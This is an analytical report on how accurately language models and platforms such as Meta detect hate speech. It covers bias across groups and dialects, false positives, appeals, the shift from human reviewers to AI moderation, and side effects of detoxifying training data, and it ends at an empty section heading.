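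In a September 2026 test on the whole HateCheck suite, four models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash) all had a balanced accuracy above 0.95. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful posts a model catches and the share of harmless posts it lets through. HateCheck has been public for years, so its posts may have been in the models' training data, but the scores are still very good.

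Wang and Song then compared each hateful sentence about women with the same sentence about the other six groups. Hy4 missed roughly one in ten of the statements about women and one or two in a hundred of those about the other groups, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. MiniMax missed only two hateful statements about women.

The models also had to explain their verdicts. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. In 30 templates, Hy4 failed to flag the version about women but flagged versions about other groups. Its explanations showed this contrast between a personal matter and an attack on a group in 22 of them, and DeepSeek's did so in 9 of 16 such templates. The pattern is too regular to be an accident, although a model's explanation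 may not reveal what produced its verdict.

The models' verdicts can be partly defended. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a stranger, whereas people who write "that trans person" have chosen to mention something they could have left out. A threat to murder "that woman" is therefore weaker evidence of hatred for a group than the same threat against "that trans person", and GLM's verdicts differed accordingly. But this defence doesn't apply to "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 also missed.

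Some of the other errors are errors only under HateCheck's definition. Hy4's miss rate for hateful statements was 2.9 points higher for those about immigrants than for those about other groups. It treated one of them, "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country", as political commentary. HateCheck labels that sentence hateful, but Meta's rules allow it. All four models also misclassified the same 26 posts. Of these, 24 were abuse of individuals or of targets that HateCheck doesn't protect, such as "You are human garbage", which the models labelled hate speech, repeating the old confusion between hate speech and toxicity.

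The choice of group made little difference on harmless sentences. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of harmless posts about Black people and no more than 3.6 percent for any other group. Although this resembles the bias of the older classifiers, 8 of the 13 wrongly flagged posts about Black people used reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. When Wang and Song compared identical sentences, the gap shrank to 3.6 points, and most of the other gaps disappeared. Fasching and Lelkes found something similar with positive sentences that contained no slurs. Most systems gave these an average score below 0.02, while Perspective and Mistral's moderation service gave them about 0.1.

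At least one model, MiniMax, still had trouble with counter-speech. It flagged 27 of 173 posts that quoted hate speech to challenge it, even though its explanations described the offensive words as a quotation. A platform could not easily catch such errors by sending uncertain cases to a person, because MiniMax reported at least 90 percent confidence in 84 percent of its mistakes.

Wang and Song tested no American or European models, and all their test posts were short and artificial. Their results are strong evidence that high overall accuracy can hide unequal treatment, but they don't show how common the problem is.

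### Does a definition help a model?

In an experiment by Ross and colleagues, showing people Twitter's rule did not help them agree about hate speech. Wang and Song ran an equivalent test on their models by adding HateCheck's definition to the prompt. That definition lists sex among the protected characteristics, so it should have corrected the models' errors about women.

Hy4's gap fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but neither change is statistically significant. The models sometimes cited the definition but still treated an attack on women as a personal attack.

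The definition had a much clearer effect on Hy4's results for immigrants, whom it doesn't mention. The gap for them grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and for some of the new misses Hy4's stated reason was that the list left immigrants out. HateCheck counts these as errors, but a literal reading of the definition supports Hy4, because it protects national and ethnic origin, not immigration status. Anyone who writes a list of protected groups for a language model should expect it to treat groups left off the list as unprotected.

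Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested more directly whether models apply the rule they are given. They wrote three narrow rules and had each model apply one at a time to the same texts. The first rule prohibited harsh language but exempted words that were mild, joking or quoted. The second prohibited hostile intent, whatever the wording. The third prohibited practical instructions for causing harm.

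On 20,000 online comments from the Civil Comments dataset, GPT-5.2 flagged 94 percent of the texts that broke the rule on harsh language. But it also flagged many that fell under the exception, and its accuracy was only 63 percent. Under the rule on hostile intent, GPT-5.2 flagged just 33 percent of violations and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 25 percent. Both did far better on a dataset from OpenAI, where GPT-5.2 flagged 90 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 80 percent. Even so, the models often classified a text the same way under two rules that called for different classifications.

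The correct answers in this study came from another language model, GPT-4.1, which scored each text on six qualities. A formula then turned the scores into labels. For hostile intent, those labels matched human ones on OpenAI's dataset 75 percent of the time, so some of the apparent failures may be GPT-4.1's mistakes. The direction of the errors is still informative, because older classifiers also flagged rude jokes and missed polite hostility.

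Together, these experiments suggest that a definition of a sentence or two helps a model little, and that pages of specific rules and exceptions help more. Research on human annotators suggests the same.

### Reclaimed slurs

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) gave language models the harder task of deciding whether a slur was reclaimed or derogatory. They used the 300 posts that Black, queer and female annotators had labelled for the IYKYK project. They compared Perspective with four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and four systems built for moderation: OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard.

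Kappa between each system and the annotators' majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. Agreement was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word. Nearly every system agreed with Black annotators about the n-word less often than expected by chance, and the best kappa was 0.04. About 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed usage, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have beaten every system that was given the basic prompt.

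WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and almost every derogatory one, the most extreme result in the audit. It was also the least fair test, because the Allen Institute for AI built WildGuard mainly to screen conversations with chatbots, and Chance and Chang had to record a label of "derogatory" whenever it classified a request as harmful.

Two other features of the audit may make the systems look worse than they are. The annotators often disagreed, so no system could have matched them very closely. They were also told to assume that the author belonged to the group the slur targets, but the basic prompt did not include this instruction. When the author is unknown, it is reasonable for a model to rate a post containing the n-word as more likely to be hateful.

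A longer prompt stated the assumption and defined both kinds of usage. With this prompt, F1 scores for finding reclaimed slurs rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's service, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. Chance and Chang treat this mainly as a test of definitions. But some of the improvement may have come from telling the models who was speaking, which a real platform often doesn't know.

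The new instructions that improved ShieldGemma made it less likely to flag reclaimed slurs, but also less likely to flag derogatory ones, so a platform using these instructions would miss more abuse. In the models that wrote explanations, the definitions changed the wording more than the reasoning. For example, the word "reclamatory", which appeared in the longer prompt, became the most distinctive term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory.

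Chance and Chang can't say why the systems did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. They point out that the reclaimed b-word is common far beyond the group it targets, so models have probably been trained on more friendly examples of it. The rules may also contribute, since ShieldGemma's policy, for instance, lists racial slurs as a violation and does not mention reclaimed ones. The models in this audit are mostly small or date from 2024, but GLM's mistakes in September 2026 suggest that the problem persists in newer ones.

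### Dialect and ethnicity

If the speaker's identity matters so much, one option is to tell the model who is speaking. Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) tested how four models responded to this information in *Who Speaks Matters*. They introduced each of 3,000 posts, 600 of them hateful, with a phrase such as "The Indian person said", then repeated this for British, Singaporean, Jamaican and African American speakers. In a separate test, they left out the speaker's ethnicity and had a small language model, Llama-3-8B, rewrite each post in the relevant dialect.

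Stating the ethnicity changed about 2 percent of GPT-4-turbo's verdicts, while rewriting the post in dialect changed 8 to 11 percent. The older GPT-3.5-turbo changed its verdict on 20 to 23 percent of the rewritten posts. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) published another version a year later, using a slightly different set of models. They also found that dialect changed verdicts more often than stated ethnicity did, and that larger models changed their verdicts less often.

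These figures don't show a simple bias against minorities. British dialect changed GPT-4-turbo's verdicts slightly more often than African American dialect did. The two strongest models still judged most harmless posts harmless in dialect, and their verdicts changed mainly on hateful posts, which they now accepted. Across the models, though, a harmless post was more likely to be relabelled hateful in African American or Jamaican dialect than in the other dialects, which is similar to the results for older classifiers.

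The rewriting of posts into dialect was also unreliable. One hateful post, about wanting to shoot children "like a good American", became a British post recommending "a good ol' fashioned British bashing". If a model classified the two differently, the reason may have been the milder threat rather than the dialect. In 372 of the 15,000 rewrites, Llama-3-8B refused and returned an apology, which no detector should classify as hateful. Native speakers checked a sample and found most of the dialect reasonable, but text written by real speakers would be a better test.

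### Political personas

In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models moderate differently when they imitate people with different political opinions. They started with 200,000 personas, which are short descriptions of invented people. These ranged from schoolteachers to political activists, according to the University of Queensland (2026). Each model took a 62-question political test in the role of each persona. The researchers then picked sets of 400 personas with extreme results and had the models judge posts in those roles.

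Giving Llama 3.1 70B a persona hardly changed its overall accuracy, which was 78 percent with or without one on 10,000 posts about various identity groups. But the model flagged 37 percent of the posts when given libertarian-left personas and 32 percent when given authoritarian-right ones. With the left-wing personas, it caught more hate speech but also wrongly flagged more posts, so the two effects on accuracy nearly cancelled out.

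The difference was larger for 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, all labeled hateful in the dataset. The table shows the share that Llama 3.1 70B flagged.

| Target of the post | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 70% | 51% |
| Left-wingers | 61% | 41% |
| Republicans | 56% | 68% |
| Right-wingers | 63% | 76% |

Left-wing and right-wing personas were each more likely to label attacks on their own side as hateful. Qwen 2.5 32B showed the same pattern more weakly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest text model, left-wing personas flagged more content regardless of its target. Larger models may be better at imitating partisans, including their double standards, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

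No sensible platform would tell its moderation software to act like a political extremist. But the experiment shows that a prompt can bias a model without lowering its accuracy, so a platform that monitored only accuracy would not notice. The experiment doesn't show which way a model leans without a persona, which is what critics of political bias most want to know. Few rulebooks protect political affiliation, so people could also disagree about whether many of these posts were hate speech.

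In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) found that models with safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests, judged hate speech more accurately than "uncensored" models with little of it, at 69.0 percent against 64.1 percent. Political personas also influenced the safety-trained models less. Some suspect that safety training makes models prudish or partisan moderators, but these results count against the idea that removing it would produce a more neutral judge. The models also differed in other ways, so Selvaganapathy and Nasim caution against crediting the training alone.

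Both kinds of model had trouble with irony, performed unevenly across targeted groups and were overconfident. Their accuracy was far below the 95 percent that Wang and Song's models achieved on HateCheck. The models and scoring methods differ, but much of the gap is probably because HateCheck's posts are deliberately unambiguous.

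## How much legitimate speech is removed by mistake?

Hateful posts are rare on most sites, so even a detector that seldom makes mistakes can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of hateful posts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. The table shows its results for a million posts on a site where 0.5 percent of posts are hateful and on one where 5 percent are.

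| | 0.5% hateful | 5% hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 4,500 | 45,000 |
| Harmless posts | 995,000 | 950,000 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 9,950 | 9,500 |
| Precision | 31% | 83% |

The detector is equally good in both columns and makes about the same number of false accusations. Its precision is higher on the nastier site only because there is more hate speech there to find. The general formula is:

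precision = (prevalence × share caught) / (prevalence × share caught + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

If 0.5 percent of posts were hateful, a detector that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others would have a precision of 0.0045 / (0.0045 + 0.00995), so about 31 percent of the posts it flagged would be hateful. Its precision would range from 8 to 74 percent if 0.1 to 3 percent of posts were hateful, the range that Wiegand and colleagues cited for abusive tweets. On a test set that was half hateful, its precision would be 99 percent.

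To reach 90 percent precision on the first site while catching 90 percent of the hateful posts, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless post in 2,000. The commercial services that Hartmann and colleagues audited in 2024 wrongly flagged between 1 and 77 percent of harmless test posts. But many of those posts were much harder to classify than ordinary traffic. A service that wrongly flags reclaimed slurs will hardly ever flag a comment about somebody's holiday, so its false positive rate on a real site should be far lower.

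A flag doesn't have to lead to a removal. Suppose the platform raises the threshold until the detector catches only 60 percent of hateful posts but wrongly flags just 0.1 percent of harmless ones. On the first site, it would then flag 3,000 hateful posts and 995 harmless ones. Precision would rise to 75 percent, but 2,000 hateful posts would stay up instead of 500.

Alternatively, the platform could keep the lower threshold and have people check all 14,450 flagged posts. If the reviewers judge nine in ten correctly, they remove 4,050 hateful posts and 995 harmless ones, a precision of 80 percent. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because people often misjudge the same harmless posts that detectors misclassify, such as jokes containing slurs. The platform would also have to pay the reviewers. It could use a second program instead, but this helps only to the extent that the second program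 makes different mistakes from the first.

### Deleted comments in Germany, France and Sweden

Outsiders can measure over-moderation by tracking which comments disappear. *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024), a report by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, used this method on 1,276,731 comments from 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in three countries. Over two weeks in June and July 2023, 43,497 of the comments were deleted. Legal experts then assessed the deleted comments under each country's law.

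| | Comments deleted | Share of deleted comments that were legal |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Germany | 0.58% | 99.7% |
| Facebook, France | 1.19% | 92.1% |
| Facebook, Sweden | 0.46% | 94.6% |
| YouTube, Germany | 11.46% | 98.9% |
| YouTube, France | 7.23% | 87.5% |
| YouTube, Sweden | 4.07% | 94.6% |

The think tank concluded that deleting legal comments may be a more serious problem than leaving illegal ones up. The last column can't support that conclusion, because it doesn't show how many illegal comments stayed up. If nearly all comments are legal, even random deletion would remove almost entirely legal ones.

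Platform rules also prohibit much more than the law does. Spam is usually legal, and so are many insults. The researchers classified some of the deleted comments as legal hate speech, which Facebook and YouTube prohibit.

On average, over 56 percent of the deleted comments were general expressions of opinion, such as support for a controversial candidate, and contained no verbal attack, hate speech or illegal content. Critics of moderation should worry about these deletions if a platform made them.

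But the researchers could not tell whether the commenter, the page's owner or the platform had deleted a comment. When a politician's staff delete criticism from the politician's page, they may be suppressing legitimate speech, but the deletion is not a detector's error. Only a quarter of the pages and channels published their own rules for comments, so commenters often could not know what the owner would allow.

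The think tank's director, Mchangama (2024), argues in *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France, and Sweden* that platforms probably play a large part in the deletions. He notes that in early 2024 Meta found nearly 95 percent of the hate speech it acted on before any user reported it. But that figure is a share of Meta's own actions, so it doesn't show how many of the missing comments Meta removed and how many someone else did.

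The study also suggests that Germany's figures may be especially high because platforms feared fines under a German law on illegal content. But YouTube and Facebook both faced that law, and YouTube's deletion rate in Germany was about 20 times as high as Facebook's. Something else must account for much of that difference, perhaps YouTube's spam filters or the habits of channel owners.

### What Meta counts as a mistake

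Platforms know which posts they removed and why, so they can estimate their error rates without guessing why a post disappeared. In late 2025, Meta began publishing a worldwide estimate of its precision, the share of removals that were correct. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), precision was more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, the averages were about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

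By Meta's own estimate, about one removal in ten is a mistake. Meta also points out that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted, but people post hundreds of billions of items a quarter. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, which together come to over half a million a day.

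Most of these mistakes probably had nothing to do with hate speech. Meta's precision figure covers all its rules, including those on spam, nudity and fraud. In the European Union, hateful conduct accounted for only 4 percent of the posts Facebook removed in the first half of 2025. If the proportion is similar worldwide, a drop in precision on hateful conduct from 99 percent to 60 percent would lower the overall figure by less than two points.

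Meta also decides what counts as correct. In the Oversight Board's German case, Meta left up a post about "gang rape specialists" because of an unpublished presumption about ambiguous accusations. If the presumption had gone the other way, Meta would have counted a removal as correct. A precision figure measures how consistently a company follows its own rules, so people who think the rules forbid legitimate speech will find more mistakes than the company does.

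Changes in the number of mistakes are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that the company cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 percent since January of that year. In the same period, Meta stopped looking proactively for most lesser violations and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in early 2025, the fewest since 2018. A platform that removes fewer posts will usually remove fewer by mistake, even if its judgement is no better. The drop in mistakes is still an improvement for free speech, but it comes partly from moderating less.

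Software errors can also reverse such gains quickly. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled false positives for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls "a very brief period". A faulty detector can affect more posts than a careless human reviewer because it can misjudge every post it scans.

### Who appeals, and who wins

Appeals give a separate estimate for hate speech. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers the European Union from January to June 2025. The last column below shows restored posts divided by complaints.

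| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Complaints | Restored after a complaint | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 197,216 | 22,804 | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 312,166 | 54,020 | 17% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 396,344 | 218,366 | 55% |
| All reasons | 23,800,120 | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 35% |

Facebook restored about 2.5 percent of the posts it had removed for hateful conduct. That would be the error rate if every wronged user had complained and Facebook had decided every complaint correctly. But only about one removal in five led to a complaint. If users who didn't complain had been wronged as often as those who did, the rate would be closer to 12 percent. Neither figure is a firm limit, and some of the complaints concerned posts that Facebook had removed before January.

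Complaints about hateful-conduct decisions succeeded less often than complaints in any other category that Meta lists for ordinary posts. This could mean that Facebook's hate-speech decisions are unusually good, or that complaints about nudity, for example, are easier to settle. A second reviewer can usually tell whether a photograph shows nudity, but someone reviewing a remark about immigrants has to make the same doubtful judgement as before, under the same rules. Facebook and Instagram took 0.9 hours or less to decide half of all complaints from people whose posts or accounts they had restricted, which leaves little time to find out what a speaker meant.

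Complaints succeeded much more often when Facebook had demoted a post, meaning that it showed the post to fewer people, than when it had removed one. Facebook demoted 48,115 posts as possible hateful conduct, almost all of them automatically. Users complained about 9,516 of these demotions, and Facebook reversed 4,358, or 46 percent. Meta explains that a higher reversal rate is to be expected because a demotion doesn't mean a post broke the rules. Still, a user whose post reaches fewer people loses some of the benefit of being allowed to speak, and a count of removals doesn't include that loss.

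Facebook also publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reversed. For ordinary posts, across all its rules, the rate was 10.7 percent in English, 18.5 percent in German, 20.6 percent in Spanish and 23.1 percent in Italian, but 6 percent in Romanian. The detectors may be worse in some languages, or speakers of those languages may complain more. Meta calls the measure approximate because "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored".

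### Arabic and Hebrew

Those figures cover only the EU's official languages. The best-known comparison outside them is a review of Meta's moderation in Arabic and Hebrew during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. Meta hired the consultancy BSR to carry out the review, which was published in September 2022. It concluded that Meta had over-moderated Arabic more than Hebrew per user, and under-moderated Hebrew more than Arabic.

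BSR traced the gap partly to Meta's software. Meta had a detector for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its systems found potential violations in Arabic far more often. Meta may also have sent some Arabic posts to reviewers who did not know the dialect. Instagram also mistakenly hid the hashtag #AlAqsa, which is the name of one of the holiest mosques in Islam, from its search results. This happened because a contractor's employee had copied a term from an American sanctions list that named the Al-Aqsa Brigades, an armed group.

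BSR found no evidence that Meta intended to discriminate and described the bias as unintentional, but the effect on Palestinian users was the same either way. The review supports the critics' claim that moderation errors fall unevenly on different groups. It is weaker evidence about hate-speech detectors, because many of the disputed decisions involved Meta's rules on terrorist organisations. The public version also gave the direction of the gaps but not the error rates.

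### The EU's 630 million records

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to record each moderation decision in a public database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analysed the 630 million records that eight social networks filed for the second half of 2025.

The database contains information about each decision, such as the date, the grounds and whether software was involved, but not the post itself. Nobody can therefore use it to check whether the platform was right.

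Even the number of decisions is uncertain. The same law makes platforms publish summary reports, which Trujillo and colleagues compared with the database. YouTube reported almost 30 million actions taken on its own initiative against user content under its terms of service, but only about 170,000 such actions appear in the database. X reported nearly 21 million, and none appear. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no records as fully automated. X marked nearly all its records as involving no automation, even though it had supposedly made the decisions almost as soon as people posted.

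Platforms also have to report how well their automated systems perform. These are some of their figures, again for all rules combined. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that a system catches.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86% | 0.15% |

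If YouTube's figures are right, its systems missed more than 99 percent of the posts that broke its rules but were still almost 99 percent accurate, because nearly all posts are harmless. Facebook's high precision and 52 percent recall are more believable, and imply that its software would seldom remove a harmless post but would leave up nearly half of those that break the rules.

X's three near-perfect figures are consistent under the base-rate formula only if about three quarters of the posts in its test broke the rules. On ordinary posts with a prevalence of 0.5 percent, a system with the same error rates would have a precision of only about 46 percent. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe one set of posts, because precision and recall that high would make accuracy at least 88 percent. Snapchat may have averaged its results across countries. The platforms evidently did not all run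 the same kind of test, so ranking them by these numbers would be a mistake.

### Language models take over from reviewers

In the calculation at the start, human reviewers raised precision from 31 to 80 percent. Meta is now giving much of that work to language models. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI for enforcing its rules "over the next few years", adopting each system once it consistently did better than existing methods. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the tools are built on large language models and that Meta will rely less on moderators from outside companies such as Accenture.

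Meta reported that, in early results, its new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 attempted scams a day that no team had noticed. It said the systems also work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas the older technology covered about 80 languages. That could help with the kind of gap BSR found. But none of the published examples concerned hate speech, and judging hate speech depends much more on who is speaking and why than spotting a fake shop or a stolen password does.

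By June, language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests, and the company aimed to automate at least 90 percent in some categories by the end of the year. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) attributes these figures to the *Financial Times*. Meta told the newspaper that its models made 13 percent fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10 percent more violations. Some employees warned that the company was moving too fast with too little oversight.

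A 13 percent reduction in the error rate is useful but modest. If human reviewers misjudged ten posts in every hundred, the models would misjudge between eight and nine. Because software is cheap to run, Meta may also review more posts than before, and making 15 percent more decisions would be enough to bring the total number of mistakes back to its previous level.

Meta says the figure is an average from its latest tests, which could hide worse results for some rules or languages. The comparison may also make the models look more accurate than they would be if they searched all posts, because they probably review posts that a user or another program has already picked out, where violations are much more common. In Majumdar and colleagues' test on randomly chosen Bluesky posts, at least 45 percent of the posts that each general-purpose model flagged were harmless.

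*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises a much bleaker account that employees gave *The Guardian* on 25 November 2026. One called the change "really a mess". Staff said the systems often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. Some teams have shrunk to half or two thirds of their former size, and others have disappeared. One employee said it had become much harder for wronged users to reach anyone who could help, even if they knew somebody at the company.

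Meta replied with the same 13 and 10 percent figures and pointed out that users can appeal. Both accounts could be true, since the models could make fewer mistakes on average while doing worse in some languages, and the remaining mistakes could be harder to correct. The employees are well placed to notice such problems, but they gave no error rates, and seeing colleagues lose their jobs to the models may make them more inclined to notice failures. Meta has the error rates but also an interest in presenting them favorably. An outside audit of a random sample of removals, broken down by rule and language, would settle much of the argument.

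Appeals matter more as human reviewers do less of the initial review. In March Meta promised that people would still play "a key role" in its riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. But *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that users who had wrongly lost their accounts could often appeal only to more AI. A model that misclassified a post could easily do so again on appeal.

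Losing an account is also far worse for a user than losing a post. Even before the new systems, Facebook restored 861,537 accounts in the EU after complaints in the first half of 2025, equal to 23 percent of the number of complaints. Most of the terminations fell under "account integrity" rather than hateful conduct.

### Political accounts in the 2026 elections

The most prominent mistakes of autumn 2026 involved election campaigns, but nobody has shown that any of them was a hate-speech error. They therefore don't belong in an estimate of how often hate-speech detectors are wrong, though they are evidence of how Meta's automated systems can restrict legitimate political speech and how hard it is to find out why.

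On 17 October Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against President Trump. Wallace reports that the account went down for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action to encourage early voting, and that its administrators could not get back in for several hours. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said its network security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, and automated protections had wrongly taken down the account. If that is right, the software reacted to the account's behaviour rather than to anything the organisers had written. Meta also attributed restrictions on a Florida Senate candidate's page to an error.

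In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of limiting its reach in favour of Flávio Bolsonaro, the main opponent. The campaign cited, among other examples, an automatic translation that changed "future prisoner" to "future president" in a comment about Bolsonaro. The newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* reported that Meta's staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's.

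Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. Brazil's electoral court ordered the company to treat them equally or pay a daily fine of 500,000 reais, about $98,000. The electoral prosecutor's office argued that Meta's explanation was less convincing because the errors differed between candidates. Bolsonaro's campaign then complained of unfair treatment as well. Lula won the runoff, and in early November the court had still not decided whether to fine Meta.

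Combs (2026) reports in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that the Oversight Board criticised Meta over both the American and the Brazilian cases. In its filing to the Brazilian court, Meta listed 17 measures, including a promise that a person would review, within two hours, any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. Ordinary users have no such guarantee when a detector mistakes a joke for hate speech.

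## What do hate-speech filters do to chatbots?

To limit hate speech and toxicity in a chatbot, developers can remove offensive text from its training data, train or steer the model towards inoffensive answers, and run a separate detector over what users type and what the model writes back. A false positive on a social network hides something a person has already written, while in a chatbot it can make the model write badly about some groups or refuse to help a user say something lawful.

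The best-known evidence of these side effects dates from 2021 to 2024 and concerns models that developers have since replaced. Newer studies suggest that chatbots rarely refuse to repeat neutral text about controversial subjects, but that filters still flag mentions of some groups more than others.

### Removing text before training

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined what a filter had removed from the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, a collection of web pages from April 2019. C4's makers deleted every page that contained a word from a public list of "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. It includes slurs, but also the word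 "sex".

The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8 percent, but 21 percent of the text, because the deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the others. A longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues then estimated each page's dialect. The list had removed 42 percent of pages in African American English (AAE) and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those in white-aligned English. These estimates are rough because the dialect program was trained on tweets rather than web pages and, as in the Twitter studies, a listed word could itself have caused the program to label a page as AAE.

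C4 would have contained very little African American English (AAE) even without the blocklist. The removal rates imply that AAE made up about 0.11 percent of pages before filtering, compared with 0.07 percent afterward.

Much of the deleted text was harmless. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 deleted pages by topic, only 31 percent fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The filter was especially likely to delete pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In a small sample of deleted pages, 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sampled pages were therefore ones the filter was meant to remove, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

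*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a later comparison of filters, found that they still removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. It also found that developers had largely lost interest in filtering training data for harm and preferred to correct the model afterwards.

### Making a model less toxic

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four ways of correcting GPT-2, an early OpenAI model:

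- training it further on harmless comments
- using a toxicity classifier to adjust its internal calculations as it writes
- combining its word predictions with those of a second, smaller model
- generating ten answers and keeping the least toxic

All four rely on comments that people have labelled toxic or harmless, so they can pick up the same associations between minority groups and abuse that detectors learn from such labels.

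The researchers measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

perplexity = e^loss, where loss is the average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. If p is always 1/20, perplexity is 20, as if the model were guessing among 20 equally likely words.

Adjusting GPT-2's internal calculations multiplied its perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Combining GPT-2 with a second model could do far more damage. GPT-2's perplexity on African American English was about three times its perplexity on white-aligned English before any correction, and almost 400 times at the strongest setting shown.

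Xu and colleagues also gave the models the first halves of 100 tweets and asked crowdworkers to compare the models' continuations with those of the original GPT-2. The corrected models' continuations were less toxic but also less on topic, especially when the tweet was in AAE. One corrected model continued an AAE tweet with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) tested the effects of filtering by training models on filtered text, which Dodge and colleagues had not done. The team, from Google's sister company DeepMind, used Perspective to score the pages in C4. The strictest filter kept only the 22 percent of pages that scored 0.05 or less.

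Filtering reduced toxicity, at least by Perspective's own scores. Given a harmless prompt and 25 attempts, the unfiltered model produced at least one toxic continuation 44 percent of the time. The strictest filter cut this to 17 percent, and also screening the model's output cut it to 1 percent. Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen.

But after the team applied strong measures to reduce toxicity, most of the continuations that Perspective still scored as very toxic were false positives. With the strictest training filter, 30 percent of continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A developer who kept trying to lower the score would have been training the model to avoid the subject.

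The filtered model also became worse at predicting text. On the least toxic pages, loss rose by 0.17, which means perplexity rose by about 19 percent. On the most toxic pages, perplexity rose about two and a half times, which was partly intended. The original model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering did more damage to its predictions about women. It also did disproportionate damage to predictions of text about Hispanic Americans and tweets in AAE.

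These side effects were less visible in the model's writing, which raters found almost as grammatical, comprehensible and relevant as before. A model trained on little abuse may also be less useful for detecting it. A toxicity classifier built on the filtered model was slightly less accurate, with an F1 score of 0.73 instead of 0.78.

Both experiments used models that are tiny by current standards. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide further training, so the 2021 figures can't be applied to today's chatbots. The mechanism could still operate if raters mistake harmless dialect or jokes for abuse, but researchers would have to test that on newer models.

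### Screening prompts and answers

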